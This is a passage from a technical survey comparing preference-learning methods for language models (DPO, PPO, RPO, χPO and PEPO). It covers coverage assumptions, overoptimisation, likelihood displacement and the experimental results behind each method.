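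A learner needs only the second kind of coverage if it is pessimistic, meaning that it scores each policy by the lowest value that is plausible given the data. Let L(π) be this lower bound, and let the learner choose the policy π̂ with the highest bound. The true value of π̂ is at least L(π̂), which is at least L(π) for any good policy π. Since L(π) is below π's true value only by the uncertainty about π, π̂ can be worse than π by at most that amount, however uncertain the values of other policies are. The first step of this argument fails for a learner that maximises an ordinary estimate, because the estimate for the policy it picks may be far too high.

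Picking such a policy leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the true quality of the responses falls. However, a pessimistic learner will avoid C even if C is the best of the three responses.

### How much coverage each method needs

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) asked how far DPO and RLHF can each fall short on the KL-regularised objective if both learn a reward that is accurate on average over the sampled responses. They argue that the textbook equivalence of the two methods requires a much stronger condition, that the implicit reward is correct for every response, and that no learning algorithm can guarantee this.

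For DPO they prove a bound proportional to the largest ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) that any policy can have for any response, and show that DPO has no guarantee when this ratio is unbounded. For example, if the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the optimum at β = 1 is (0.8, 0.2, 0), a DPO policy whose first two log-ratios are both 0.01 too low fits the rewards almost perfectly. But its first two probabilities add up to 99%, and the other 1% goes to the third response. Since the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

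RLHF needs the ratio to be bounded only for policies near the reference. If rewards lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. For a policy to beat the reference on the RLHF objective, its gain in expected reward must exceed its KL penalty, and that gain is at most 2R.

The difference in the theorem is real, but neither bound is very informative about an actual language model. A language model gives every response some probability, so DPO's ratio is finite, but it is at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is astronomical. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on RLHF's divergence is 20. A policy within that limit could always give a response that the reference policy gives twice in a billion attempts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios, and that RLHF would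 fail in the same way as DPO if its reward model's scores were unbounded. Huang and colleagues go further and class both DPO and PPO as methods that need coverage of every policy.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot find every policy that does so. Their counterexample also has a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. The DPO loss approaches zero whenever the second response has no probability, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) is a solution, whereas RLHF can never use the third response. As in Song and colleagues' proof, the difference depends on a reference probability of exactly zero. In the A–B–C example, where C has a reference probability of 1%, every DPO solution with positive probabilities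 is also an RLHF solution for some reward that fits the data. The methods differ there because of the limit on the reward.

Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where the comparisons covered only some of the responses. The reward model overrated some of the responses left out, and DPO made some of them more likely, raising one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO used the faulty reward model but kept their probabilities low. The theory predicts this for a penalty computed on the policy's own samples.

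Song and colleagues added this kind of KL penalty to DPO in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which is different from the HyPO that treats the reference policy as neutral on some pairs. The model generates responses during training, which are used to estimate the KL divergence and don't need labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. PPO still had a higher win rate on the summaries in earlier work with a similar set-up, so the missing penalty does not explain the whole difference between DPO and PPO.

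### Adding pessimism to DPO

Developers often add a supervised term to the DPO loss that trains the model to give the preferred responses a high probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this term from pessimism. In their setup, an adversary chooses the reward function after seeing the policy. The adversary tries to make the policy look bad compared with a baseline policy, but is penalized for fitting the comparisons poorly. If the policy relies on a response C that appears in no comparison, the adversary can lower C's reward without penalty. The learner picks the policy that does best against this adversary, with the usual KL penalty.

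This looks like a hard problem with two players. But if they can move in the opposite order without changing the outcome, the learner's best reply to each reward is the known formula for π*. Substituting the log-ratio for the reward, as in DPO, leaves a single loss:

DPO loss + ηβ E[ −log π(y|x) ],

where the responses y come from the baseline and η sets the strength of the adversary. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses as the baseline. In the example these are A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Among all the minimisers of the DPO loss, the new term selects (0.8, 0.2, 0), because that policy leaves nothing for C.

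Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall relative to any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The proof requires that the order of the two players' moves not matter, which holds if any mixture of two reward functions in the class is also in the class. A neural network of fixed size may not meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues found an example where the supervised term fails without it.

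In their example, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of ½. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and the class contains only two reward functions, one for each way of assigning those rewards. With 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 gives the rare response with zero reward 60% of the time and the safe one 40%. The supervised term doesn't help, because the two candidate policies differ only in which rare response they make more likely and give everything in the data the same probability.

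Huang and colleagues change the KL penalty instead. The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is (κ(π) − 1)/2 when the data come from that policy, so penalising it means penalising poor coverage directly. As Wang and colleagues had found, this penalty alone does not permit DPO's substitution, but adding the KL penalty back makes it work again. The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO in one line. With z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the implicit reward becomes

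β (z + log z) instead of β log z.

The extra z matters only when a response has become much more likely than it was under the reference policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000. With the combined penalty, the limit is on the order of 11. In the rare-response example, χPO has the same wrong reward as DPO but gives the safe response 93% of the time and the worthless rare one 3% of the time.

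The new loss alone does not determine what happens to C in the first example, because it still depends only on A and B. The theorem for χPO also assumes a limit on the implicit rewards. A policy that makes C 95 times as likely as the reference does has an implicit reward for C of 4.6 under DPO but 99.6 under χPO, so even a generous limit excludes that policy. Huang and colleagues further assume that the data come from the reference policy and that the policy class contains the optimum. Under these assumptions, their guarantee needs coverage of only one good policy, and the class does not have to be convex. The best choice of β depends on that policy's coverage coefficient, which developers do not know. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as other bounds based on the Bradley–Terry model do.

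Both guarantees require some knowledge of where the responses came from. Developers often lack it, for instance when they train a small model on responses from a proprietary model whose probabilities they cannot see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, base their pessimism on disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, using small adapters on a shared model. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after an adjustment that puts them on a common scale. If one policy has learned by accident to favour C and another has not, the second one's lower value limits the combined probability of C.

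Nobody can compute the combined probabilities for every response, but it is possible to sample from them. The method draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the response is under the member that gives it the lowest probability. This takes longer on prompts where the members disagree. In most of their experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time.

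| Method | Change to DPO | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a supervised term | A baseline that the data cover, and a convex-like reward class |
| χPO | Replaces log z with z + log z | Data from the reference policy, and bounded implicit rewards |
| PEPO | Combines several policies by their lowest probability | A tabular policy class |

PEPO's requirement is the most restrictive for language models. The method's error bound is proportional to the number of possible responses, so the bound is meaningless for responses of ordinary length. Barla and colleagues say the main open question is how to get a guarantee that covers general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

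### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In Razin and colleagues' experiment with "Sure" and "Yes", the preferred response became less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the margin. The loss falls just as much when the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 1 and that of the rejected one drops by 3 as when the preferred one's rises by 2 and the rejected one's stays fixed. When both responses become less likely, the probability they lose must go to other responses.

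If every response had its own logit, a small training step on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely. Displacement on a single pair therefore comes from shared parameters. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which each token has a vector, and the token's logit measures how well this vector matches the network's hidden representation of the prompt. Training on a pair moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector matches that direction.

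For example, the vectors might have a single entry for agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If annotators prefer "No" to "Never", the direction of training is −1 − (−2) = +1. Each unit of movement lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the model starts with probabilities of 80% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", then after two units it has about 13% for "No", 0.2% for "Never" and 87% for "Yes". The DPO loss has fallen because the ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 8 to 59, but "Yes" is now the most likely response.

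Real models can behave this way. When Razin and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

The same extrapolation can be useful. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features lie on a line, with the second halfway between the first and the third. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and 80% of annotators prefer the second response to the first. A log-linear policy trained on this pair gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. Both compared responses have become less likely, and the third has become more likely even though it was not in the comparison. If the reward rises along the line, the third response is the best one, so the shift is an improvement. Displacement is therefore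 harmful only when the network's features extrapolate in the wrong direction, and we cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether they do.

DPO can make a model less safe even when the training data favours refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each prompt in an unsafe set and labelled refusals as preferred. The model already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of pairs. DPO lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and lowered Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training had no other objective, so the drop was not a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. Because the models wrote the responses themselves, the result also shows that sampling from the reference policy, the usual advice for better coverage, does not prevent displacement.

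Their analysis suggests that the preferred response loses the most probability when the two responses in a pair have similar hidden representations. They measure this similarity with a score that adds up the representations along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred response's sum. To test the score, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

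Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more.

### DPO against PPO and online training

In the original 2023 experiments, DPO did slightly better than PPO on summaries. Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, after considerable work on tuning PPO. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts before reinforcement learning. A basic version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%. Whether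 DPO or PPO does better can thus depend on how well PPO is tuned. Letting the reference policy move also loosens the KL penalty, so the tuned PPO no longer has quite the same objective as DPO.

For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless responses and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses. PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. When they ran further rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%.

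A test on safety data shows the effect of coverage more clearly. The reference policy was initially trained on general instruction data, whose responses differ from those in the safety dataset, and DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. When the reference policy was first fine-tuned on safe responses from the safety dataset, the figure rose to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. Coverage theory predicts both improvements, since each step brings the compared responses closer to what the model produces. It does not explain why DPO's responses were still much less helpful than PPO's, according to the dataset's official scoring model.

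The programming results fit the theory less well. On the harder CodeContests problems, where each model submitted its ten best attempts out of a thousand, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none and often wrote meaningless code. This failure is consistent with the theory, under which DPO can move probability to responses outside the data. But on APPS, where most of the pairs came from the model itself and test cases supplied nearly perfect labels, repeated DPO lowered the score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 34.2%. Correct and incorrect programs for the same problem can look very similar, so displacement may be part of the cause. PPO also received the test results directly as its reward, so these experiments do not compare two ways of learning from human preferences.

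Other work from 2024 suggests that fresh samples help. According to Song and colleagues, Yunhao Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why online methods outperform offline ones and concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential. Fahim Tajwar and colleagues found that online sampling and contrastive losses like DPO's had distinct benefits. The later experiment by Swamy and colleagues, in which a reward model labelled new summaries for DPO, is consistent with both findings, since the reward model could apply what it had learned to the policy's own responses.

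Pessimistic methods have had smaller gains in experiments that kept the rest of the training the same. With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's responses beat DPO's in 56% of comparisons for a model based on Mistral 7B and 54% for one based on Gemma 7B. Each test used 150 prompts, so both results are within two standard errors of an even split. On AlpacaEval 2, RPO's length-adjusted win rate was 23.3% and DPO's was 21.2% for the Mistral-based model, and the two methods were nearly equal for the Gemma-based one.

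The clearest evidence of overoptimisation in DPO comes from Barla and colleagues, who trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tracked their win rates against the initial model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version, which is expected if the loss cannot measure what happens to responses outside the data. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, as long as it combined enough policies.

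They also compared PEPO with the other two remedies, χPO and DPO with a supervised term, each at its best point in training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the initial model, χPO won 70.7% and DPO with a supervised term won 69.7%. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. All standard errors were below two points. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, including GPT-4, so the conditions for the other two guarantees did not hold. This may explain PEPO's lead, but the lead could also come from combining several models, which can reduce ordinary noise. PEPO generates text more slowly than DPO, and it produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained model, so developers can use it only as the last step of training.
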